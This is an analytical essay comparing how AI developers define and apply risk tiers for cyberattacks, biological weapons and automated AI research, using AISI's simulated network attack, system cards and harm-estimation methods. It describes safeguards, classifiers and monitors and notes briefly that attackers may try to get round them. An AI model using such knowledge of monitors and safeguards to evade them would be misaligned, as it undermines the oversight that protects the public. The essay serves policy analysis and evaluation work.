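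Words for probability raise a similar difficulty. Anthropic's Risk Report, in its analysis of AI systems with unintended goals, describes some possibilities as "very unlikely" and others as "somewhat unlikely". Readers of the climate reports gave such phrases very different numerical meanings. Another developer could use the same words for a risk ten times as large, and readers could not tell unless both companies gave numbers.

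### The safeguards attached to each tier

Some apparent comparisons of risk are comparisons of safeguards. Anthropic's term "AI Safety Level" (ASL) referred both to a class of models and to the protections they needed until October 2024, when Anthropic restricted it to the protections. Comparing "ASL-3" with OpenAI's "High" therefore means comparing a set of protections with a level of capability. A company can apply ASL-3 protections as a precaution without having concluded that the model needs them.

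The safeguards at the lower end are broadly similar. Anthropic plans to maintain classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous exchanges), access controls for trusted users, rewards for people who report weaknesses, and security controls. OpenAI requires protection against misuse before release and security controls for the model. An outsider could compare these measures directly, for example by counting the hours skilled testers need to defeat each company's filters.

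The upper tiers trigger very different responses. For CB-2, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use and to draw up policy proposals that would help governments detect threats early. It recommends RAND Level 4 security to the industry but does not include it in this plan. OpenAI's version 2 requires the company to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic could therefore continue developing a model that OpenAI would have to stop working on, even if both companies agreed about how dangerous it was.

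OpenAI's *Path to Astra* has since described safeguards for Critical cybersecurity capabilities. These safeguards can be expensive, and Constantin reports that the company's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%. A company deciding whether a model belongs in such a tier knows that the decision will affect its costs, and those costs differ between companies.

Anthropic's requirements have also changed in form. As GovAI describes it, the company's first policy matched capability levels with the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable, and committed the company to pause if it couldn't provide them. The current policy instead calls for "a strong argument" that attackers won't become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic found lists of controls too rigid for future models. An argument can adapt to new threats and addresses harm more directly. But it is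 harder for outsiders to check than a list, because judging it takes expertise and often confidential evidence, rather than just confirming that each control exists.

Anthropic partly addresses this through outside review of its Risk Reports. Reviewers receive a nearly complete version of the report and publish their comments, including any disagreement with the company's main claims. The policy requires this review only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits information that a reasonable outside researcher would need to judge the overall risk. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee it, can also request a review. In principle, the same reviewers could examine another developer's report, which would give outsiders assessments of both companies by the same people.

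### Cyberattacks

For cyberattacks, the three companies define different kinds of things. OpenAI defines capabilities. A model is High if it removes obstacles to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. It is Critical if, with suitable tools, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and write working exploits without human intervention. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

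Google DeepMind defines its critical level for cyber risk by outcome. In version 3.0, a model reached that level if it gave enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm at severe scale. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, even in version 3.4.

Suppose software companies learn to repair every newly discovered flaw within a day. A model's ability to find and exploit flaws stays the same, so its tier at OpenAI should not change. But attackers now have far less time to use the flaws it finds, so the expected harm falls, which weakens the case for Google DeepMind's critical level. The two companies could start with the same classification and end with different ones because of a change that neither company made.

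Conversely, a model might reach Google DeepMind's level while falling far short of OpenAI's Critical. One that made ordinary fraud and extortion slightly easier for a million criminals could cause a great deal of additional harm without finding an unknown flaw. It might reach that level if Google DeepMind counted many small attacks together, but perhaps not if the company considered only individually high-impact attacks.

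Anthropic has no tier for cyber abilities, which is different from rating a model "Low". Its Risk Reports must cover the dangers listed in its policy, but the company can add others, so it can still test a model's cyber abilities. As with chemical labels, a blank doesn't necessarily mean that there is no hazard. An accurate table therefore leaves Anthropic's cell empty instead of filling it with "no risk".

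There are also several public versions of OpenAI's cyber threshold. When OpenAI announced that Astra had met it, the company wrote that the model could work "without a person guiding each step". The framework requires the model to work without human intervention. A model that needed a person to step in twice during a long operation would fit the announcement's description, but arguably wouldn't meet the framework's condition.

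Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) summarised OpenAI's framework more loosely, describing a model as Critical if it could independently discover unknown flaws in secure systems, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks with little or no human guidance. Under that description, a model could qualify by finding flaws it could not exploit. The article also listed harmful persuasion among the framework's high-risk areas, although OpenAI had moved persuasion out of the framework in April 2025. Anyone comparing Google DeepMind's thresholds with this summary would partly be using a scheme that OpenAI had abandoned.

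### Scores and scenarios

Some developers use a different kind of threshold. In its August 2025 framework, xAI set one of its limits for biological and chemical misuse as a score, requiring its model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions. On a set of 200 questions, a model would have to answer no more than 9 to pass.

This limit is clearer than "significant uplift" because anyone with the same questions and marking rules could repeat the test and check the result. But it measures how often a model responds to dangerous requests, with its training and safeguards in place, rather than how capable it is. A highly capable model that refuses almost everything would pass, while a weak model that answers every question with useless instructions would fail if the marker counted any answer as a response. A pass at xAI therefore doesn't imply a rating below High at OpenAI, or vice versa.

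In its February 2025 framework, Meta instead started with catastrophic outcomes, such as the spread of known chemical and biological weapons to people of low or moderate skill, and wrote threat scenarios that could lead to them. It rated a model Critical if the model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a scenario, and High if the model gave significant help towards a scenario without enabling it.

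Meta's "High" therefore had a lower threshold than OpenAI's, at least for these weapons. Suppose a new model enables a novice to make a known biological weapon, and no other tool can do so. The model meets OpenAI's definition of High, but at Meta it would have been a candidate for Critical. A reader who matched the tiers by label would have placed it in OpenAI's Critical tier, which is one tier too high.

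Because of the word "uniquely", Meta's rating also depended on which tools were already available. If a rival's model was equally capable, a new model could have avoided Meta's Critical tier for that reason, but it could not have avoided OpenAI's High tier the same way.

### Surveys and scores of the frameworks

Several organisations have compared larger numbers of frameworks using a consistent method. In December 2025, METR examined twelve companies' policies for common elements and found capability thresholds in nine. It also looked for elements such as security for model weights, safeguards on release and conditions for stopping development. This comparison reliably shows which elements are common, but not where each company sets its thresholds, because a policy with a threshold at minor assistance and one with a threshold at complete automation each count once.

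The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, includes a table of developers' tiers. The table quickly shows which hazards each company covers and how many levels it uses. But it has to shorten the definitions, which can remove phrases such as "and deploy" or "relevant" that could decide a borderline case. Entries that look the same are worth comparing more closely, but the table alone doesn't establish that the tiers are equivalent.

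In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the research organisation SaferAI graded twelve frameworks in more detail, using 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where accidents can kill people. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they supervise the process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 52%.

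These scores are useful for putting pressure on companies. A company can see where a competitor has a better procedure and copy it, and a low score for numerical risk limits marks an omission that makes comparison difficult. But the scores measure the quality of a document. Two companies that each publish a precise threshold, a probability, a test and a full list of safeguards could both get full marks for clarity, even if one acts when a model could cause 100 expected deaths and the other acts at 100,000.

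A low score doesn't show that two tiers differ, either. One company might describe its threshold in a vague sentence and another in ten pages, yet their staff might make the same decision about every model they have seen. The overall percentage also depends on how much weight each criterion gets. If one framework has better governance and another better risk analysis, giving governance more weight could change which one ranks higher.

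All three surveys predate Anthropic's rewrite of February 24, 2026 and Google DeepMind's introduction of tracked levels in April. Their general findings about missing numbers and vague wording probably still hold, since the current texts have many of the same features. Their descriptions of particular tiers at these companies need checking against the newer editions.

### Commitments that depend on a comparison

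The companies themselves need to compare their tiers and safeguards because some of their commitments depend on what competitors do. If Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models can make a strong argument that they have contained catastrophic risk, it promises to match or exceed their overall risk reduction, delaying its own development and deployment if necessary. If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

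OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

Both provisions require someone to judge whether safeguards at two companies are comparable, and OpenAI's also requires a judgement about whether a competitor's system is high-risk. The competitor's own label isn't enough to decide this, because a model that falls below a competitor's very demanding definition of "High" might still be placed in OpenAI's High tier. OpenAI would have to test the model or rely on someone who had. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know whether its commitments apply and will then have to use its best judgement.

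## How the same AI capability has been classified by different developers

In spring 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran models from Anthropic and OpenAI through the same simulated cyberattack. Its results let outsiders compare the models without relying on the companies' own labels, which would have been little help because OpenAI rated its model High and Anthropic had no tier for cyberattacks.

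### One simulated attack, two developers

The simulation is a company network that a model has to take over in 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives AISI's first results for the Anthropic model. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, which it did in 3 of 10 runs, and it completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

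OpenAI released GPT-5.5 later in April. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and safeguards, gives AISI's result as 1 run out of 10. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave new figures for both companies' models. By then, AISI had tested a version of Mythos Preview saved later in the model's development.

| Model | Runs finished | Published |
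|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | 3 of 10 | April 2026, by AISI |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 of 10 | April 2026, by OpenAI |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | May 2026, by AISI |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | May 2026, by AISI |

Ten runs are too few to measure a success rate precisely. A model that succeeds one time in five has a 38% chance of finishing at most one of ten runs, and a 32% chance of finishing three or more. GPT-5.5's two results could therefore differ by luck alone, and in its May post AISI doesn't explain the change. Luck could also account for the gap between 3 and 6 for Mythos Preview, but other evidence suggests that the newer checkpoint was stronger. It finished a second simulation, of an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 runs. Neither the earlier checkpoint nor GPT-5.5 had finished that simulation.

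People who disagreed about how Mythos Preview compared with GPT-5.5 had sometimes tested different versions of Mythos Preview. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, an early version was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, but the version that Anthropic gave its partners was much stronger. A risk tier assigned to "Mythos Preview" could therefore be right for only one of these versions.

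AISI judged that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended company networks without human help once given access, and that GPT-5.5's result might indicate the same ability. The simulated network has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended network.

OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High for cybersecurity but below Critical. Anthropic had no cybersecurity tier for classifying Mythos Preview. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that an earlier version of Anthropic's policy mentioned sophisticated cyberattacks as a possible danger without deciding on a threshold. Anthropic dropped the category in February 2026, less than two months before it announced Mythos Preview. Anyone who took the missing tier to mean low risk would have concluded that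 GPT-5.5 was more dangerous, although it did no better than Mythos Preview in any of AISI's published runs of the simulation.

### Safeguards without a tier

Anthropic gave only a small number of vetted partners access to Mythos Preview, to find and fix flaws in software. Anthropic wrote in the model's system card that this decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company based it on test results, which included the model finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers.

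Anthropic also monitored how the partners used the model. It sorted their activity into uses that are almost never innocent, such as making a computer worm, uses that are sometimes legitimate but could do serious harm, and everyday security work that someone could misuse. It didn't block any of these uses, because the partners needed the model for defensive work. For models on general release, it planned to block the first category and, in most cases, the second.

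OpenAI released GPT-5.5 much more widely and relied on blocking misuse. It trained the model to refuse clearly harmful requests and added a two-stage monitor, in which a fast program picks out conversations about cybersecurity and a second model blocks high-risk answers. Customers who verify their identity can apply for fuller access, and OpenAI can suspend accounts that look malicious.

The two sets of safeguards are hard to rank by strength. A criminal with no connection to Anthropic's partners could not use Mythos Preview, but could open an OpenAI account and try to get around the monitor. A malicious employee at one of the partners would have faced monitoring but no blocks. The ranking depends on how many such criminals and employees there are and how well the monitors work, which readers cannot learn from either company's tier (or lack of one).

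In June, Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had extra safeguards that blocked high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. According to the system card covering both forms, Claude Mythos 5, for trusted partners, had the relevant safeguards removed. A tier based on capability before safeguards would include both forms, but one based on risk after safeguards might not.

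The missing tier still makes Anthropic's safeguards less predictable. Anterola and colleagues note that Anthropic's policy contains no commitment to apply safeguards when its tests find dangerous cyber capabilities. OpenAI committed in advance to protecting a model rated High. Anthropic applied substantial safeguards to Mythos Preview, but it could have released the next such model without them and still complied with the literal terms of its policy's thresholds.

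### Applying OpenAI's tiers to Anthropic's model

To an outsider, it seems clear that OpenAI would have rated Mythos Preview at least High, since automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws is enough for that tier. Anthropic reported that the model found previously unknown flaws in real software with minimal human steering, and in many cases turned them into working demonstrations of an attack.

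It is harder to judge whether the model would reach OpenAI's Critical tier, which requires exploits of every severity in many well-defended systems, with no human intervention. It is unclear whether "minimal" steering counts as no intervention. Anthropic also ran one of its main tests on a version of Firefox without some of the browser's usual layers of protection. When outside testers gave an early version of the model a properly configured, fully updated environment to break out of, it found no new way to do so. OpenAI's own staff might have disagreed about whether the model was Critical.

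AISI's simulation gives the fairest comparison of the two models, but it doesn't test whether they can find unknown flaws in well-defended systems. AISI built the network around common weaknesses such as outdated software and reused passwords, so a model that finished all ten runs would have shown only that it can string known weaknesses together. A shared test can therefore rank two models reliably and still provide little evidence of whether either has crossed a particular threshold.

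OpenAI used a different test to rule out Critical for GPT-5.5. It gave the model a large computing budget and had it look for flaws in widely used, well-protected software, including web browsers. The model kept up research projects for several days and found promising flaws, some of which it could partly control, but it never produced a complete working attack. OpenAI treated this as evidence both that the model was High and that it was not Critical. AISI's figures can't substitute for running the same test on Mythos Preview.

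Anterola and colleagues think that Google DeepMind's cyber threshold and OpenAI's High threshold describe roughly the same harm. But Google DeepMind's threshold depends on expected harm, and AISI's results come from a simulated network, where no one could be harmed. Applying the threshold to those results would require a further estimate of how many attackers would use the model and what they would do with it.

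### When a developer can't rule a tier out

Suppose two companies set the same threshold for a higher risk tier, and both think there is a 20% chance that a model has crossed it. One company moves a model up if that chance is at least 5%, while the other does so only if it is above 50%. Only the first company will put this model in the higher tier.

When the first company labels a model "Below Critical", it thinks the chance that the model is Critical is under 5%, which is quite reassuring. The second company could give the same label to a model with a 45% chance of being Critical. Its "Critical" label is therefore a stronger warning than the first company's. Developers don't publish figures like these, so readers have to infer each developer's rule from individual cases.

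In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, based on preliminary tests and the views of experts. It immediately paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements, limited the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring all autonomous use of the model, including during training. OpenAI formally rated Astra Critical more than three weeks later. The main change in between may have been the amount of evidence, so a jump on September 1 in a chart of OpenAI's ratings could wrongly suggest that the model had suddenly become more capable.

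With GPT-5.5, OpenAI had positive evidence for High and ran a test specifically to rule out Critical. But ruling out a capability is difficult because a model may fail a test for reasons that an attacker could fix. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound, since better prompts, further training or longer runs could reveal more capability. A small sample can also miss a capability. GPT-5.4 finished AISI's simulation in none of its ten runs, but a model that succeeds one time in five would fail all ten about 11% of the time.

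In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that it is "hard to be confident" whether a model passes CB-1, the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons. Mythos Preview could provide specific, useful information that might save even experts a lot of time. Anthropic applied its filters and access controls without settling whether the model passed the threshold. It explained that once adequate safeguards are in place, it may analyse the threshold in less detail because the answer matters less to its overall assessment of risk.

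This makes sense for a company deciding what to do, since the safeguards would be the same either way, but it leaves outsiders with no classification to compare.

Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, citing its weaknesses in open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgement and choosing between hypotheses. But it was uncertain how much the model might speed up people who were already experts. It also concluded that the model had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, with less confidence than for any earlier model. OpenAI's treatment of Astra in August looks more cautious, but it concerned a different hazard, and there is no way to tell how likely each company thought it was that its model had crossed the threshold.

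A developer can also settle a doubtful classification by comparing the new model with an earlier one. Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.8 was not more capable overall than Mythos Preview, so it did not repeat all the tests its policy calls for. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that this reasoning holds only if the new model is no better in any relevant respect. Opus 4.8 had outperformed Mythos Preview on two chemical and biological tests, though Anthropic gave those results little weight. In July, Anthropic similarly began its assessment of Claude Opus 5 from the finding that the model was not more capable overall than Fable 5. Such comparisons save effort, but if the first classification was wrong, later ones may repeat the mistake.

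The earlier assessment may also have applied a different threshold, because Anthropic rewrote CB-2 in May, after assessing Mythos Preview and before assessing Opus 4.8. The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 4.8* that the policy describes the change as a revision, while the Opus 4.8 system card describes it as a clarification. He considers the new version strictly harder to meet, because a model must now stand in for a world-leading specialist, whereas before it only had to give significant help.

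He is right about that part of the definition, but the harm requirement seems to have loosened. In April, the weapon had to have the potential to do far more damage than COVID-19, while the current policy requires consequences at least comparable to COVID-19. A model that could replace a specialist in making a weapon about as deadly as COVID-19 would not have qualified in April but could now. The two versions therefore overlap, and a model that doesn't qualify under one may still qualify under the other.

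### How the test setup moves a result across a line

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, with a setting that uses more computing power on each answer. One of OpenAI's biology tests has multiple-choice questions that people without hands-on experience would struggle to answer, and experts score 80% on it. GPT-5.5 scored below 80% when OpenAI left out the questions the model refused to answer. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 81.67%. A developer that used the expert score as the cutoff between tiers would have put the same model in two tiers, depending on the setting. OpenAI's classification was not affected because it already treated GPT-5.5 as High in biology.

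Scoring rules can have a larger effect. Irregular, a security company, gave GPT-5.5 eleven long cyberattack challenges. The model solved seven of them at least once, but its average success rate was 26%. If a developer set a threshold at half the challenges, GPT-5.5 would reach it only if a single success were enough to count a challenge as solved, not if the developer used the average success rate.

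The choice between these rules can also change which model ranks higher. On AISI's hardest short tasks, GPT-5.5 ranked first when AISI counted tasks solved at least once in five attempts (90.5%), but second on average success per attempt (66.7%). In April, AISI had reported an average of 73% for Mythos Preview on expert-level tasks. The margins of error are wide, at about 13 to 16 percentage points for GPT-5.5, so the true order is uncertain under either rule.

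A reversal like this can happen when one model is more consistent and the other succeeds at a wider range of tasks. Suppose model X always solves the same seven tasks out of ten, while model Y solves nine of the ten in three out of every five attempts. X averages 70% and Y averages 54%, but Y solves more tasks at least once. An attacker who can retry easily would prefer Y, and one who would be caught after the first failure would prefer X. The right scoring rule therefore depends on which kind of attack the developer is worried about.

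AISI also has to choose how many tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) a model can use. For its estimates of progress over time, it limits models to 2.5 million per task. Without that limit, the latest models succeed so often on the short tasks that AISI can't estimate how long a task they can handle. In the simulated networks, it allows up to 100 million, and it expects that many models would do even better with more.

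The low limit is useful for comparing models, but it understates what an attacker with more money could do. It could also distort the comparison, since AISI finds that recent models gain more from a larger budget than older ones do. A developer deciding whether a model belongs in a higher tier has good reason to test it with the largest budget a plausible attacker could afford. That may require a different test from the one that best ranks the models.

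The way an analyst draws a trend line can also affect an assessment. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if AI has compressed two years of progress into one. As part of its assessment of Mythos Preview, Anthropic combined the results of many tests into one index and compared how fast its best models had improved before and after a chosen point. The later pace was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on which of three points it used.

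Anthropic did not treat this as crossing the threshold, because it attributed the faster progress to human research. Staff who made the advances told the company that AI had given them no significant help. Employees estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic calculates that this less than doubles the speed of overall progress, partly because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. These arguments are reasonable, and outside reviewers received further details, but the public cannot check the most important evidence because Anthropic keeps the research advances confidential.

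### Cyber classifications up to September 2026

The table gives the cyber classifications of some of the two companies' leading models.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Cyber tier | Main evidence the developer gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | No tier exists | Found and exploited unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers |
| April | GPT-5.5 | High | Found promising flaws in well-protected software but built no complete attack |
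| August | Astra | Critical not ruled out | Preliminary tests and expert assessments |
| September | Astra | Critical | Further evaluations |
| September | Claude Mythos 5.1 | No tier exists | Matched or beat Claude Mythos 5 in Anthropic's own tests |

Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 and its general-use counterpart, Fable 5.1, as having the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any models it had released. This compares them only with Anthropic's earlier models, so it does not show whether they are more or less capable than Astra. The fact that only Astra has a Critical rating is no evidence either way.

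OpenAI's High tier also covers a wide range. It includes GPT-5.4, which never finished AISI's simulated attack, and GPT-5.5, which did. GPT-5.5 also had an average success rate of 26% on Irregular's long challenges, against 9% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 Instant was the first of OpenAI's Instant models to be treated as High (*GPT-5.5 Instant System Card*, 2026), and OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same rating before it assessed Astra. If models this different share a tier at one company, an outsider could not tell from a High rating at a second company which of them its model resembles.

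### Capability, cut point and decision rule

The biology ratings are harder to interpret than the cyber ones because both companies have a biology tier. OpenAI treats GPT-5.5 as High, while Anthropic was unsure whether Mythos Preview had crossed CB-1. GPT-5.5 might be more capable in biology than Mythos Preview. OpenAI's threshold might be lower, since its wording requires help with creating a weapon but not with deploying it. OpenAI might also be more willing to place a model in the higher tier when in doubt. The published documents are consistent with all of these explanations, and more than one could be true.

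A neutral tester can check the first explanation. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5. On questions about expert knowledge, the later version was among the best models it had tested and beat every human expert. Results on longer practical tasks were less conclusive, partly because the model often refused them. If SecureBio published results for Mythos Preview on the same tests, outsiders could compare the two models' abilities, as they can with AISI's simulation. They still would not know whether any remaining difference in ratings came from where the developers set the cut point or from how they treated doubt.

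The companies could separate those two by adding a step to the kind of exercise that bank regulators run. As well as rating the same test results, each company would estimate the chance that the model has crossed that company's threshold, and state how high the chance must be before it moves a model to a higher tier. If both estimate 20% and only one moves the model up, they differ in how they treat doubt. If their estimates differ, they may have different thresholds or may read the evidence differently. To help distinguish these, they could also rate an invented model whose abilities are certain, such as one that can help a chemistry graduate make a nerve agent but not spread it. AISI could supply the test results for a similar exercise on cyberattacks, but Anthropic would first need a cyber threshold to apply to them.

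## Converting AI thresholds into a common unit

Anthropic has no cyber threshold to compare with OpenAI's, but an outsider can still compare their models by estimating how much harm each would do, whatever tier its developer puts it in. Anterola and colleagues published the most direct attempt in July 2026, seeking a common floor for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and a shared way of measuring models against it. They set a floor for cyberattacks based on a test and one for automated AI research based on the speed of progress, but none for biological weapons.

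### From a test score to an amount of harm

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a way to turn a model's test score into a yearly amount of harm. An analyst starts with a specific kind of attack, defined by who attacks, whom they attack and how. For cybersecurity, the paper's suggested categories give 560 combinations, so the analyst drops the implausible ones and picks a small set to represent the rest.

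The expected yearly harm from each type of attack is then the product of four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. For example, if 200 criminal groups make 50 attempts each, 2% succeed, and a success costs the victim $1 million, the baseline harm is $200 million a year. If an AI model lets each group make 60 attempts and raises the success rate to 3%, the harm rises to $360 million, so the model adds $160 million a year.

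The chance of success is usually the hardest quantity to estimate, so the analyst breaks an attack into steps and multiplies their probabilities. This also shows which kind of help from a model matters most. An attack with three steps that each succeed half the time works 12.5% of the time, and a model that made one of those steps certain would double this to 25%. But if one step succeeds only 1% of the time, a model that made the other two certain would still leave the attack with a 1% chance of success.

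The baseline comes from past incidents and published statistics, which an expert then reviews. To test this review, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one expert and three false numbers, and noticing a planted error is easier than knowing the right value.

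The analyst then connects the model's test score to these quantities. The best models must still score well below the maximum on the test, researchers must accept it as a good measure, and its tasks must resemble what an attacker would do. The analyst picks about five tasks of increasing difficulty. For each one, experts estimate how likely a criminal group would be to succeed at this step of the attack with a model that could reliably solve that task but nothing harder.

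The experts answer alone, discuss their answers and then revise them. They give a range as well as a best guess. A Monte Carlo simulation repeatedly draws values from these ranges and recalculates the harm each time. The analyst can then make a claim such as "a model that scores above X has a 90% chance of adding more than $1 billion of damage a year", and compare it with a limit that a company or regulator has set.

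This takes experts up to a month of part-time work for a single kind of attack. To save time, Murray and colleagues also had a language model simulate five cybersecurity experts. Its estimates closely followed the trends in estimates from one of the two human expert groups. Two developers could therefore apply the same method to the same test score and get different estimates of harm because they asked different experts.

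### Added harm from cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues use a slightly shorter formula. For each kind of attack, expected harm is

*N × P × h*

where *N* is the number of attempts in a year, *P* is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and *h* is the harm from a success. They calculate this with and without the AI model, subtract the second figure from the first, and add up the differences across all kinds of attack. They then multiply the result by *s*, which represents the release condition. It equals 1 if any customer can use the model over the internet, less than 1 if the developer restricts access, and 2 if anyone can download the weights, because people can then copy the model and remove its safeguards.

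The baseline for harm without AI is $500 billion a year. It comes from an estimate by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026), who scaled up surveys of British businesses and American individuals and considered global spending on security. The 90% confidence interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The FBI recorded $16.6 billion of losses in 2024, but that figure includes only crimes that people reported to it.

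They divide the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack, then estimate how much harm a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add. For phishing, the baseline is 80 million attempts a year, of which 10% succeed, each causing $10,000 in harm. They assume that the model leads to 20% more attempts, and that 12% of these succeed. The added harm is 16 million × 0.12 × $10,000, or $19.2 billion. Across all ten kinds of attack, the added harm is $67.9 billion a year if the model is open to the public.

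| Release condition | Multiplier | Added harm a year, with a $500 billion baseline | With a baseline of $100 billion to $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | 2 | $135.8 billion | $27.2–271.6 billion |
| Public access | 1 | $67.9 billion | $13.6–135.8 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.45–0.60 | $39.3 billion | $7.9–78.7 billion |
| Screened customers | 0.001–0.09 | $0.32 billion | $0.06–0.63 billion |
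| Internal use | Close to 0 | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

The multipliers for filtered and screened access depend on the attacker. For example, Anterola and colleagues assume that screening customers almost eliminates the added harm from unskilled criminals but works less well against governments, which can set up front companies.

They compare these totals with $1 billion a year, a figure they take from California's AI safety law, where it applies to a single incident. To reduce $67.9 billion to $1 billion, a developer's safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access. The target would be about 7.4% with the low baseline and about 0.7% with the high one.

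The paper repeatedly warns that most of its inputs are its own assumptions. Its numbers for the ten kinds of attack were chosen to add up to $500 billion, and its release multipliers have no source. The multipliers matter most for screened access, where the estimate would rise above $1 billion if screening let through a little over three times as much harm as assumed. The paper therefore treats 1.5% as a target for auditors to check, and doesn't claim that any company's screening achieves it.

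They are more confident that public access would add over $1 billion, because this holds for the whole range of baselines. But $1 billion is only 0.2% of $500 billion. Any popular model that made cybercrime very slightly easier would exceed this limit, so it would do little to distinguish dangerous models from ordinary ones.

The total also depends only weakly on the capability that makes people worry about Mythos Preview. About 73% of it comes from phishing, common malware, email scams and ransomware against small businesses. AISI's 32-step simulation affects only the estimates for attacks on large companies. If Mythos Preview had never finished the simulation and everything else stayed the same, the total would still be $49.9 billion. For GPT-5.5, Anterola and colleagues use a success rate of 2 in 10, between the published results of 1 and 3, and get $55.9 billion. Using 1 or 3 would give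 $52.9 or $58.9 billion. These differences are much smaller than the tenfold uncertainty in the baseline, although an error in the baseline would change the totals for both companies' models by the same proportion, so their order would stay the same.

The authors also assume that a model's success rate in the simulation equals its success rate against real companies. Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 runs, so they assume that 60% of the extra attacks on large companies would succeed. But AISI's simulated network had no active defenders. The authors also multiply estimates for each step of such an attack, which gives a success rate of 8.4%, and they don't reconcile the two figures. Using 8.4% would cut the added harm from attacks on large companies from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion.

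Other choices make the total too low or too high. The calculation counts only extra attempts, so it leaves out any help the model gives to existing criminals. If all phishing attempts succeeded 12% of the time, the added harm from phishing would be $35.2 billion instead of $19.2 billion. The authors also assume that AI does not help defenders, which raises the total. If defensive AI cancelled out all the added harm from the simpler crimes, the total would fall to about $18 billion.

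### A common floor for cyberattacks

Under the floor that Anterola and colleagues propose, a developer would have to apply enhanced safeguards to any model that can finish all 32 steps of the simulation with a budget of 100 million tokens. The software around the model and the number of runs would be fixed in advance, and the test wouldn't use any of the dollar figures above. Both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 would have met this condition, so Anthropic would have had to apply the safeguards to Mythos Preview whether or not its own policy included a cyber threshold.

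The fixed token budget is essential because success rose by up to 59% when testers increased the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off. Without a fixed budget, one company could find that its model never finishes the simulation while another finds that an equally capable model does.

The paper adds a statistical condition so that the result doesn't depend on one lucky run. The floor applies only if the lower end of the Clopper–Pearson interval is above zero. This interval is the range of true success rates that are reasonably consistent with a test result. For 2 successes in 10 runs, the paper gives a range of about 3% to 56%.

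This condition doesn't do what they intend. With *n* runs and one success, the lower end of a 95% interval is the success rate *p* at which there would be a 2.5% chance of at least one success:

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.025*

For 10 runs, *p* is about 0.25%. It is above zero for any number of runs, because a model with no chance of finishing would never have succeeded. With no successes, the lower end is exactly zero. The condition is therefore met if, and only if, the model finishes at least once, even by luck.

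The number of runs makes a much bigger difference. A model that finishes 1% of the time has about a 10% chance of meeting the floor in 10 runs, but a 63% chance in 100 runs. Anterola and colleagues would fix the number of runs in advance but don't say what it should be. If each company chose its own number, the same model could be above the floor at one and below it at another.

Testers could guard against lucky results by requiring the lower end of the range to be above 5%, which would take at least 3 successes in 10 runs or 7 in 50. A model with a true success rate of 1% would almost never meet this standard. A model with a true rate of 20% would meet it only 32% of the time with 10 runs but about 90% of the time with 50, so testers should use more than 10. Of GPT-5.5's two published results, 3 in 10 would meet the standard and 1 in 10 would not.

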